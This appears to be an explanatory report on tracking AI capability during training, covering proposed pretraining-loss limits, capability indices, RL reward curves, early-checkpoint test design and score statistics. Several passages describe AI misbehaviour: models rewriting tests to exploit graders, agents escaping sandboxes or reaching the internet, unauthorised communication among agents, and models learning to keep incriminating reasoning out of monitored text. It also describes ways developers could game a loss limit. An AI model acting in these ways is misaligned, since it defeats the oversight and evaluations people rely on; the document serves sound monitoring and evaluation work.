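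The philosopher Toby Ord raised the more basic doubt that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Anthropic's figures make an artefact somewhat less likely. In December, Kaplan published the company's loss curve from Claude 1 onwards, including three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and, 凤凰网 reports, a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Two companies with separate data and methods therefore report rapid recent progress, although both measure it on code.

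### Differences in tokenizers and test text

The two curves have similar uses but different units. Kaplan notes that each company measures loss on its own data. Only the curves' shapes can therefore be compared, as Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. One reason is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. A common loss limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

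Suppose one company's tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of code into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token. Another company's tokenizer splits the same code into 300 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.75 per token. The total loss is 225 nats in both cases, or 0.32 bits per byte, so the models predict the code equally well. On OpenAI's scale, however, the first model would appear to match GPT-4, while the second would appear able to make discoveries in mathematics.

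Three OpenAI employees responded to Davidmanheim's objection by saying that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer was easy. They are right about the adjustment, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes the tokenizer problem completely. But this works only if a company reports that figure, or at least the number of tokens and bytes in its sample.

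OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published values do not correct for this. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large, so it generally splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some progress around 2024, but it could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

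The choice of test text is harder to correct for. Developers now emphasize code more in training, so a model's loss on code could fall quickly while its knowledge of other subjects improved slowly. The best evidence on this comes from Ivanov's study of models whose weights anyone can download, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured their losses on three mixtures of web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions hardly changed with the mixture. Losses on single datasets agreed less consistently. This suggests testing on a broad mixture instead of a single codebase like OpenAI's.

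Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. This would make the companies' results comparable, provided the text stayed out of their training data. A safety team comparing checkpoints from one run doesn't need a shared dataset, because the tokenizer and test text stay the same throughout.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

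Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using it alone as a limit is that it does not measure what the model learns in RL. He shows this by comparing the losses with Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures below for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
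|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 went through much more RL, which taught it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

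A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's appears to follow the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from Epoch AI. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assumes that a model with ability C will score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results at once. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-4o's 127 points would correspond to a score of 21%, o1's 142.5 to 56% and o3's 149 to 71%.

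This can place two checkpoints on one scale even if they were given different tests, which helps when old benchmarks become too easy partway through a run. The scale is somewhat arbitrary. As with IQ, a ten-point gain near 130 may not represent the same improvement as one near 150. Each score also has a margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range of about 151.5 to 158.4. On that scale, the difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is too small to mean much, while the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is beyond doubt. An index also can't replace tests for particular dangers, since a model could gain ten points from mathematics alone.

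Loss and the index also differ on when progress accelerated. The best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* attributes the change to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat during that time, so it did not reflect most of the progress of 2024 and 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that almost three years after GPT-4, GPT-5.2 had barely improved on it in pretraining.

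Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss before RL and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

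The OpenAI pairs suggest that RL can add ability much faster than that. The index rose 22 points at nearly constant loss in the 11 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025). But that period included the first move to reasoning models, while all of Ivanov's models could already reason. He is unsure whether his estimate applies to the leading companies, especially if a limit left RL as their main way to improve.

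### What changes when loss becomes a limit

A developer that uses loss to monitor its own run has every reason to measure it accurately, but under a limit on loss it would benefit from a higher measurement. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's second objection, that changes in training could raise the measured loss without weakening the model, so a developer could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. Changes in the format of the test can also affect the measured loss.

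In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because the formula takes the logarithm of zero as soon as a Z appears. A company could use a subtler trick and train a model to put half its probability on a meaningless extra token. Every real token's probability would halve, so the loss would rise by ln 2, or 0.69. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then measure 1.39, worse than GPT-3.5, and the company could recover the original model by blocking the extra token.

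An auditor who read the training code would probably notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or fill in gaps in a text, which would worsen the model's loss on ordinary prediction. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most other candidates, unless the company deliberately sabotages it.

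Kaplan's third objection is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into RL, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. RL is also the stage in which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May 2026. A limit on loss could therefore replace a fairly safe kind of progress with a riskier one. Kaplan also wants developers to track three things that pretraining does not automatically measure: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

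Larsen and colleagues agree that a durable slowdown would have to cover more than perplexity. They find it plausible that RL alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit held. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up quickly. They still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and an imperfect standard can be improved. They assume a reasonable third party would adjudicate, though Pachocki's post does not specify one.

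### From loss to benchmark scores

Researchers have been able to predict loss itself for years. Studies published in 2017 and 2020 found that it falls as a power law of the computation, data and model size used in training. In the 2020 study, led by Kaplan, the exponent for computation was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11%. Developers could train a series of small models, fit a power law to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger one. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

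A safety team can compare the loss at each checkpoint with these predictions. If the loss is well below the predicted curve, the run is more efficient than planned and the team can do its tests earlier.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder, partly because success on a task depends on getting many tokens in a row right. The probability that a model writes one particular 50-token answer is e^(−50L), where L is its average loss per token on that answer. At a loss of 0.10 this is 0.7%, at 0.05 it is 8%, and at 0.02 it is 37%. A steady fall in loss can therefore look like a sudden jump on a benchmark that gives credit only for complete answers. Measuring the probability that the model assigns to each correct answer avoids part of this problem.

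A common method is to predict a model's loss on the answers to a benchmark, then convert that loss into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller models. In a test on eight standard benchmarks with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predictions for four benchmarks were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error on the other four, whose scores were also noisy from one checkpoint to the next, was 6.9 points. These predictions are good enough for planning a training run, but an error of 7 points could hide a model's approach to a capability threshold.

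In Ivanov's formula, loss and release date together account for 90% of the variation in scores on a broader measure, ECI, among his 19 models. But these models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so they differ in ability far more than two checkpoints a week apart. The formula also relies heavily on release date as a rough substitute for what developers learned about RL between releases, and release date has no equivalent within a single run.

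Average loss is a less direct measure of specific dangers. The same fall in loss can come from better knowledge of many subjects or from a large gain in one, and different subjects improve at different rates as models grow. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki similarly admits that he does not know what lies at 0.68. An unusually low loss is therefore a good reason to look for new abilities, but a developer has to run other tests to find out what they are.

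### Rewards and records from reinforcement learning

Once RL begins, pretraining loss is no longer informative. The nearest equivalent is the reward curve, which plots the average score of the model's attempts at each step. The run produces this curve without extra work, and the developer can watch it minute by minute. However, it is easier to misread than loss because it is measured on the same tasks the model is training on.

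Reward can rise because the model has learned to exploit the grader. In a programming task, for example, it might change the tests that check its work instead of fixing the program. If a model honestly solves 40% of its tasks throughout training but starts cheating successfully on another 20%, its reward rises from 40% to 60% even though it hasn't become better at programming. The flawed environments that worry Kaplan can cause this, and the model may start cheating on other work too.

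Even real gains in reward can be narrow. A model may learn the quirks of one set of tools, or learn to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose it finds a certain kind of security flaw in 2% of attempts before RL and in 20% afterwards, so its reward rises tenfold. An attacker who could make 200 attempts and check each result already had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once before the training. The training would matter a great deal more to an attacker with only one attempt, whose chance of success would rise from 2% to 20%.

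The curve can also fall while the model improves. Suppose the model solves 80% of the easy half of its tasks and 20% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. After a week of training, it solves 95% and 35%, for an average of 65%. The developer then replaces the easy tasks, which no longer teach the model much, with very hard ones that it solves 5% of the time. The average drops to 20%, though the model is better at every task it had before. Developers routinely replace tasks this way, so a reward curve means little without a record of task changes.

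A developer can correct for much of this by setting aside a fixed set of tasks that the model never trains on and scoring them with a grader it has had no chance to learn to exploit. These tasks serve the same purpose as held-out text. Running them costs more because the model has to make new attempts, but no more than running other agent benchmarks of the same size.

The records of the attempts are more informative than the scores because they show what the model tried, which tools it used and, in many cases, its written reasoning. They can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone has scheduled a test for it, for instance when an agent breaks out of its sandbox during a task unrelated to hacking. They also show how a model earned its reward, so a developer can tell a real improvement from a broken grader.

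People can read only a tiny fraction of the records of a training run's attempts. If a run produces 100,000 attempts a day and an agent does something alarming in one out of 10,000, there are about ten cases a day. A person who reads 100 random records has a 1% chance of seeing one. An AI model can read them all, but if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless records, the ten real cases will be mixed in with about 1,000 false ones. A second, more careful reader then has to sort the flagged records before people look at them.

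METR used this kind of AI review when it evaluated GPT-5 before release. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR found many cases of cheating by reviewing the model's reasoning. The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, which no score could have shown. The same method works on training records, which provide far more material and leave more time to act on it. OpenAI found the rise in unauthorised communication among its agents by reviewing their reasoning, but only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

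Reviewing reasoning works only as long as models write down what matters. If a developer lowers the reward whenever a reviewer flags something, the model may learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of its text while behaving as before. Better pretraining may also weaken the method. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token without first reasoning in writing, so a model with lower loss should be better at reasoning without writing. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for this and asks all frontier companies to publish how their losses relate to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, a sharp fall in loss during pretraining is an early warning that reviewers will be able to learn less from the model's written reasoning when RL begins.

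## Automatically scored tests that work on unfinished models

Loss and reward can show that a model has changed, but a developer has to give it automatically scored tasks to find out what it can now do. Early in a training run, many of those tasks show little about what the model has learned.

### Formats that software can score

Multiple choice takes the least compute of any format, because the model processes each question once and writes nothing. The software shows the model a question and four lettered answers, reads the probability it gives each letter as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as its answer. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using a fixed subset of MMLU, a widely used set of questions on academic subjects, to track an English and Italian model during pretraining. Accuracy rose from about 25% to about 55% over three phases of training.

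Guessing would give 25% on four-option questions, so evaluators often rescale the result as (score − chance) / (1 − chance), which turns 55% into 40%. Rescaling doesn't correct for questions that reveal their own answers. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) reviews a competition that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ran to design tests for early training. The organisers found that 82% of the questions in SciQ, a popular science benchmark, contained the answer word for word in the prompt. Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it, so a high score may overstate how useful the model would be to someone who doesn't have a list of options.

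Exact-answer matching suits questions with one short answer, such as a number. The model writes out a solution, and software extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one. This takes more compute than multiple choice because the model generates its solution one token at a time. Guessing rarely works, but a simple program will reject correct answers written in a different form, such as "1/2" when the stored answer is 0.5. It will also accept a correct number that came from faulty reasoning.

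In a programming test, the model reads a description of a function and writes the code, which software then runs against hidden tests. Generating the answer takes about as much computation as in a maths test, but running it requires an isolated computer. Two correct programs can look completely different and both pass. The main weakness is that a program may pass all the hidden tests and still fail on a case that nobody thought of. A program with one misplaced bracket also gets no credit, even if the rest of it is right.

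Agent tasks extend this idea from a single function to a whole computer. The model receives a goal, such as fixing a bug in a software project, and runs a series of commands to reach it. A program then checks the final state of the machine, for example by running the project's tests. In the earlier example, agent tasks took about a thousand times as much computation as multiple choice. They come closest to real work, but a shortcut that leaves the machine in the same state as an honest solution also passes the check.

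### Using another model as the grader

Many tasks, such as writing a plan, an explanation or a set of instructions, have no single correct answer, so developers have another AI model judge each response. The cost rises with the size of the grader and the length of the responses, and grading a long response with a large model can cost as much as generating it.

The graders make mistakes, and these matter most when the tested model rarely succeeds. Let p be the true share of good answers, a the share of bad answers that the grader wrongly accepts, and r the share of good answers that it wrongly rejects. The measured score is then

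m = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose an automatic scorer accepts 5% of bad answers (a) and rejects 10% of good ones (r). A checkpoint with 2% good answers will score 6.7%, and one with 4% will score 8.4%, so the score rises by only a quarter when the success rate doubles. If people grade a sample of answers by hand to estimate both error rates, the developer can recover the true share of good answers from the measured score m as (m − a) / (1 − a − r).

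The correction fails if the error rates change during training. As a model learns to write fluently, its wrong answers become more convincing, so the grader may accept more of them. *How2Everything* (2026) contains a test in which models write practical instructions. An early checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.09%, and the last checkpoint of its main pretraining stage scored 10.43%. The grader can't have wrongly accepted more than about 0.09% of the early answers, but its error rate could have been higher on the later ones, which were presumably much more plausible. People therefore have to check the grader again at several points in the run.

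Running the grader several times removes only some of its errors. In TII's competition, one team kept a question only if a model classified it as scientific in all five of five runs. This guards against random errors, but a grader that is wrong about a subject will make the same mistake every time.

### Why a checkpoint fails a test it has the knowledge to pass

A raw pretrained model's training data may state many times that plants absorb carbon dioxide. To answer "Which gas do plants absorb?" with four lettered gases as options, the model also has to match carbon dioxide to the letter C and predict that letter. A model that hasn't learned this format may spread its probability almost evenly over the four letters and score 25%.

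The simplest remedy is to remove the answer letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers ("oxygen", "carbon dioxide" and so on) as continuations. TII reports that models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters produce noisy scores near chance on MMLU during their first 200 billion tokens of training. The same models show clear learning curves on a cloze version of the questions, because they already have some of the knowledge but the lettered format fails to measure it.

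Cloze scoring needs a correction for length, because each extra token lowers the probability of an answer. Suppose the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", has a log probability of −4.2 and a wrong answer, "oxygen", has −3.0. Without a correction, the software would pick "oxygen". Dividing by the number of characters gives −0.30 for "carbon dioxide" and −0.50 for "oxygen", so the software would pick the correct answer.

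Worked examples in the prompt also help, because they show the model what kind of text should come next. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this and seven other choices. The study tested checkpoints from 26 models of 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. It compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice to see which gave scores that rose more steadily, stood out more clearly from chance and ranked models more consistently. Five worked examples did better than none in 70% of comparisons, and the cloze format did better in 76% of its comparisons.

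The biggest improvement came from scoring the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. If this probability rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, accuracy doesn't change, even though the model has learned something. Answer probability was the better score in 93% of comparisons among the small models, and accuracy was better in 6%. On three larger models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the split was 63% to 37%. Three models is a small sample, but the change makes sense because a score that detects small gains is no longer needed once a model answers most questions correctly.

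Switching formats halfway through a run would itself change the score, so a developer can use both formats from the start and take the better result at each checkpoint. *No Second Run* (2026) recommends this because any single format may underestimate the model. The highest of several noisy scores is a little too high on average, but this error is tolerable when the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous ability.

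Another remedy is to give every checkpoint the same short fine-tune before testing it, so that all of them can follow the test's format. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that, after such a fine-tune, models' rankings by perplexity agreed well with their rankings on benchmark tasks. For base models, even perplexity before the fine-tune predicted benchmark results after it. However, fine-tuning adds a small training job to every test, and the test then measures a slightly different model from the one being trained.

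*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) shows a way to avoid repeating the extra training. Its developers saved a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, gave each one the same post-training, and measured how well it then used software tools. Using only checkpoints from before step 500,000, they fitted a formula that predicts this result from the raw checkpoint's scores on 20 tests that need little compute. Its predictions tracked the results of later checkpoints. Once the formula was fitted, testing a checkpoint took one pass through the 20 tests and 16 attempts at each of a set of problems. Because the formula has so many inputs and was fitted to so few checkpoints, it might not work on a different run.

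### Agent tasks during pretraining

Until recently, developers rarely gave agent tasks to raw checkpoints, because agent software assumes the model follows instructions. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting each task as a log of thoughts, commands and results for the model to continue. The first three steps in the log come from a finished model's attempt at the same task. If the raw model repeats itself or tries to submit without changing anything, the software gives it one hint.

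The layout of the log greatly affected the score. On 100 software repair tasks, one model solved 4.33% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when the log used ordinary headings with simple tags around the commands. A safety team that tried only JSON would have concluded that the model could solve very few of the tasks.

Qin and colleagues then tested nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with eight attempts per task. The success rate was 10.15% at the end of the second of five pretraining stages and 27.30% at the end of the third. The third stage both introduced records of agents at work and increased the length of text the model could handle, so the experiment doesn't show which change raised the success rate.

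Records of the attempts show that by the end of the second stage, 97% of the model's commands were valid, but only 36% of its attempts produced a usable change to the software. In the third stage, that figure rose to 64%, and the model tested its own work much more often. The model had learned to use the tools before it learned to do the task, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

This test also detected progress that ordinary benchmarks missed. Between the two-thirds point and the end of the third stage, the success rate rose by 4.35 points, while the average of the team's usual benchmarks rose by 0.09. The opening steps from a finished model give some help, such as showing which files might matter. Every checkpoint gets the same steps, so they affect how high the scores are more than how the checkpoints compare.

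### What makes a test informative early in a run

Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*, from 2024, set out four criteria that later studies have reused. To find tests that could compare training data in nine languages, the company trained 49 models of 1.5 billion parameters, tested them at regular intervals on 185 tasks, and kept the 96 tasks that gave a reliable signal. The work used 73,000 hours of chip time, or about $146,000 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Some results were hard to foresee. XNLI, a test of logical inference, worked in six languages but failed in Chinese, and the team tried four versions before finding a reliable one.

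One criterion is that scores should rise above chance. Hugging Face dropped tasks on which models did no better than guessing for a long time, including many in mathematics. This makes sense for choosing training data, but a safety team would want to keep some of these tasks. A very hard test costs little to run, and even if the model scores zero for most of training, its first successes are important to know about.

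Scores should also improve steadily. Hugging Face measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before it and about 0 if the order is random. Five checkpoints that score 30, 32, 31, 35 and 36 have a correlation of 0.9. The company required an average correlation of at least 0.5.

Low noise is the third criterion. Scores move up and down between checkpoints even when the model's ability hasn't changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes a training method that appeared to improve a model's grammar score by 2.93 points at one checkpoint, but the effect averaged over six checkpoints was −0.28 points. Hugging Face estimated noise by training extra models that differed only in their random starting point, and wanted a test's average score to be more than 20 times the noise. For a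 test with an average score of 40%, the noise therefore had to be below 2 points.

Nobody can repeat a frontier training run just to measure noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a much cheaper substitute. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), they trained 20 models that differed only in their starting point or the order of their data. The resulting noise correlated closely with the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run, which a developer can measure at no extra training cost. They define

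noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / their average

signal = (best model's score − worst model's score) / average score

If models score between 30 and 42 with an average of 36, and checkpoints of one model vary by 1.2 points around 36, the signal is 0.33 (12/36), the noise is 0.033 (1.2/36) and the ratio is 10. Across the benchmarks studied, this ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how reliably small models predicted the ranking of larger ones. Signal alone and noise alone were both poor predictors of that reliability.

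The type of score often mattered more than the questions. When Heineman and colleagues scored 1-billion-parameter models by correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the signal-to-noise ratio was only 1.2. It rose to 7.0 when they measured the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte. The same change raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming test MBPP. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints also helped, but a safety team would take longer to notice a sudden gain. An average of the last five weekly checkpoints, for example, describes the model as it was about two weeks ago.

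The last criterion is that rankings should persist, so a checkpoint that is ahead of the previous model at the same stage should still be ahead at the end of training. In *DataDecide*, also from Ai2, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open experiment on whether rankings persist. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Comparing models of 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

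Using answer probability on the small models raised the success rate on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%. On maths, it helped predict the large models' answer probabilities but not which large model would solve more problems. This may also explain why Heineman and colleagues found such a large benefit on GSM8K, since they used bits per byte for the large models as well as the small ones. A smooth score on small models can therefore be an excellent predictor of the same score on large models but a poor predictor of how many problems those models solve, which is what a capability threshold usually concerns.

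There is fairly encouraging evidence that early test results predict later ones within a single pretraining run. TII reports that on the best tests, model rankings at 200 billion tokens mostly held until 1 trillion, though not for every model. RL can overturn these rankings. In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026), the model with the lowest accuracy before RL, 27.5%, had the highest afterwards, 61.1%. Tests that allow several attempts at each problem may better predict performance after RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to early checkpoints and found that those which more often solved a problem within a fixed number of attempts generally did better afterwards.

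Qian and colleagues show how much a ranking of models can depend on the test's set-up. They ranked six Norwegian models using two plausible combinations of format, scoring and averaging, and the two rankings ordered 12 of the 15 pairs differently. The model that came first in one ranking came last in the other. They point out that nobody knows which ranking is right. Scores on a test can rise steadily, with little noise and consistent rankings, even when the test measures something too narrow to matter.

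All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models. A frontier model will score above chance on MMLU early in its training run, but the same problems recur on tasks near the limit of its ability, and those tasks matter most for safety.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of score

All-or-nothing scoring can hide a model's progress on a long task until late in training, as with the 50-token answers described earlier. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get all ten right, and its success on each step is independent of the others. Training raises its chance of success on each step by ten percentage points a week.

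| Week | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing the task | Average steps completed before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% | 5.9 |

In week 2, a test with 100 such tasks would probably record no successes. Three weeks later, the model would complete about 35 of them. Someone who saw only the completion rate would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had improved by the same amount every week. The average number of completed steps had already risen by half in the second week.

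In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in language models' abilities come from discontinuous or strongly nonlinear scores, and that smoother scores show gradual, predictable progress. In arithmetic, for example, they replaced exact matching with the number of characters that separate the model's answer from the correct one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts the debate that followed.

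*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such a score may not measure the intended ability. If the correct sum is 4,235, the answer 9,235 has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000. Answer probability has a similar weakness in programming, because a model may give the reference solution a low probability but write a different one that works. One team in TII's competition found that a score based on answer likelihood did worse than plain accuracy on a hard version of MMLU, with an overall rating of 0.63 against 0.75.

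Some jumps also remain when researchers use a different score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Performance stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve, whether measured by accuracy or by two smoother scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models with different random starting points. On an addition task, their results fell into separate clusters even with a continuous score, so identical training plans could lead to quite different abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some jumps but not all.

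Smoother scores are therefore useful as an early warning, but a developer can't rely on them to rule out surprises. Developers also still need the all-or-nothing result. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may achieve nothing, so the completion rate is a better measure of the present danger. The partial score is more useful for judging how soon that danger could grow. The same software can record both from one set of attempts.

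### Capabilities that resist automatic scoring

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how large developers test for severe risks, with examples from around early 2025. The strongest evidence comes from laboratory exercises, studies with novices, and expert probing of the model, all of which need people.

In a study of novices, software can grade the advice the model gives. *How2Everything* shows that a model can grade written instructions at every checkpoint, although its instructions are for ordinary tasks, not weapons. But the grader can't observe whether a novice would ask the right questions, notice a mistake in the advice or give up halfway. Another AI model could play the novice, but it would have been trained on far more biology than any real beginner has read, so its success would be weak evidence that a beginner would succeed.

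Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. Developers can test some of the knowledge with questions, for instance by showing the model a failed virology experiment and asking what went wrong. The Forum mentions tests of this kind that compare the model with medical professionals. Experts write the questions once, and the software reuses them at every checkpoint. A model that fails these questions probably can't offer expert help in the laboratory. Even if it passes, it might be unable to explain to someone how to handle a sample, and only an experiment with people would show whether it can.

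In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model or make it misbehave. Software can replay every attack that worked on earlier models and count how many still work, and an AI model can produce thousands of variations. But experts also notice things that a replay misses because nobody planned to test them, such as a new ability that makes an old list of attacks irrelevant.

A program could often check the final result of a task that lasts for days, but each attempt is slow and expensive, so developers test shorter pieces. The Forum describes giving partial credit and splitting hard tasks into component skills as ways to see progress earlier. Qin and colleagues moved toward this in 2026 by separately measuring whether a model finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and produces a usable change, all within 30 steps.

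Scores on the parts of a project don't simply add up to a score on the whole. If a project has 20 parts and the model has a 95% chance of completing each one, it has only a 36% chance of completing them all without a mistake. Its real chance of success could be much higher if it notices and repairs its mistakes, but raw checkpoints are still weak at this. After a failed test, the two raw models that Qin and colleagues examined most closely made a valid new attempt at a repair about 30% of the time. The finished versions, working with their usual agent software, did so about 60% of the time. Short, separate tasks give a model little chance to show this skill, although a project lasting several days depends on it.

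## Sample size, question selection and false alarms

A test score is an estimate of a checkpoint's ability. A model that can answer half of all questions of a certain kind might get 47% on one set of 500 and 53% on another. Before treating a weekly rise as progress, a developer has to know how much the score could rise by chance alone.

### How many questions a score needs

When each answer is either right or wrong, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error,

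SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. For a score of 50% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points and the margin is ±4.4 points. A margin of ±1 point takes about 9,600 questions, because halving the error takes four times as many.

The formula fails for very low scores, which are important in tests of dangerous abilities. If a checkpoint solves none of 100 tasks, the formula gives an error of zero. But a model with a 3% chance of solving each task would fail all 100 about 5% of the time. The result shows only that the success rate is probably below 3%, and a rate that low may still be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

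The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and it can greatly understate the standard error when they aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of the questions about it wrong. For one of Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points by the simple formula and 1.34 after correcting for questions that share a passage, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Results on twenty hacking tasks that use the same server would probably be related in the same way.

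Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Miller separates this from the luck of which questions are in the test. With K attempts at each question,

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between attempts / K) / n

In Miller's example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance between attempts at the same question averages 1/6. Making four attempts per question instead of one halves the total variance, but more attempts cannot reduce it by more than two thirds. Under these assumptions, the earlier agent benchmark, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, has a margin of ±2.8 points. One attempt at each of 5,000 different tasks would take the same amount of computation and reduce the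 margin to ±1.4 points, but someone would have to write 4,500 more tasks.

On multiple-choice questions, a developer can eliminate the variance between attempts by scoring the probability the model gives to the right answer. Miller advises against trying to reduce this variance by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At a temperature of zero, a model that chose the right answer 60% of the time on a true-or-false question would choose it every time, and one that chose it 40% of the time never would. In an example with evenly spread success rates, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the whole benefit of removing the variance between attempts.

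### Comparing two checkpoints

A developer usually wants to know whether a checkpoint is better than the last one, and finding out takes fewer questions if both checkpoints answer the same set. Suppose last week's checkpoint got 250 of 500 questions right and this week's gets 270. The new checkpoint got 40 questions right that the old one got wrong, and got 20 wrong that the old one got right. The other 440 results didn't change.

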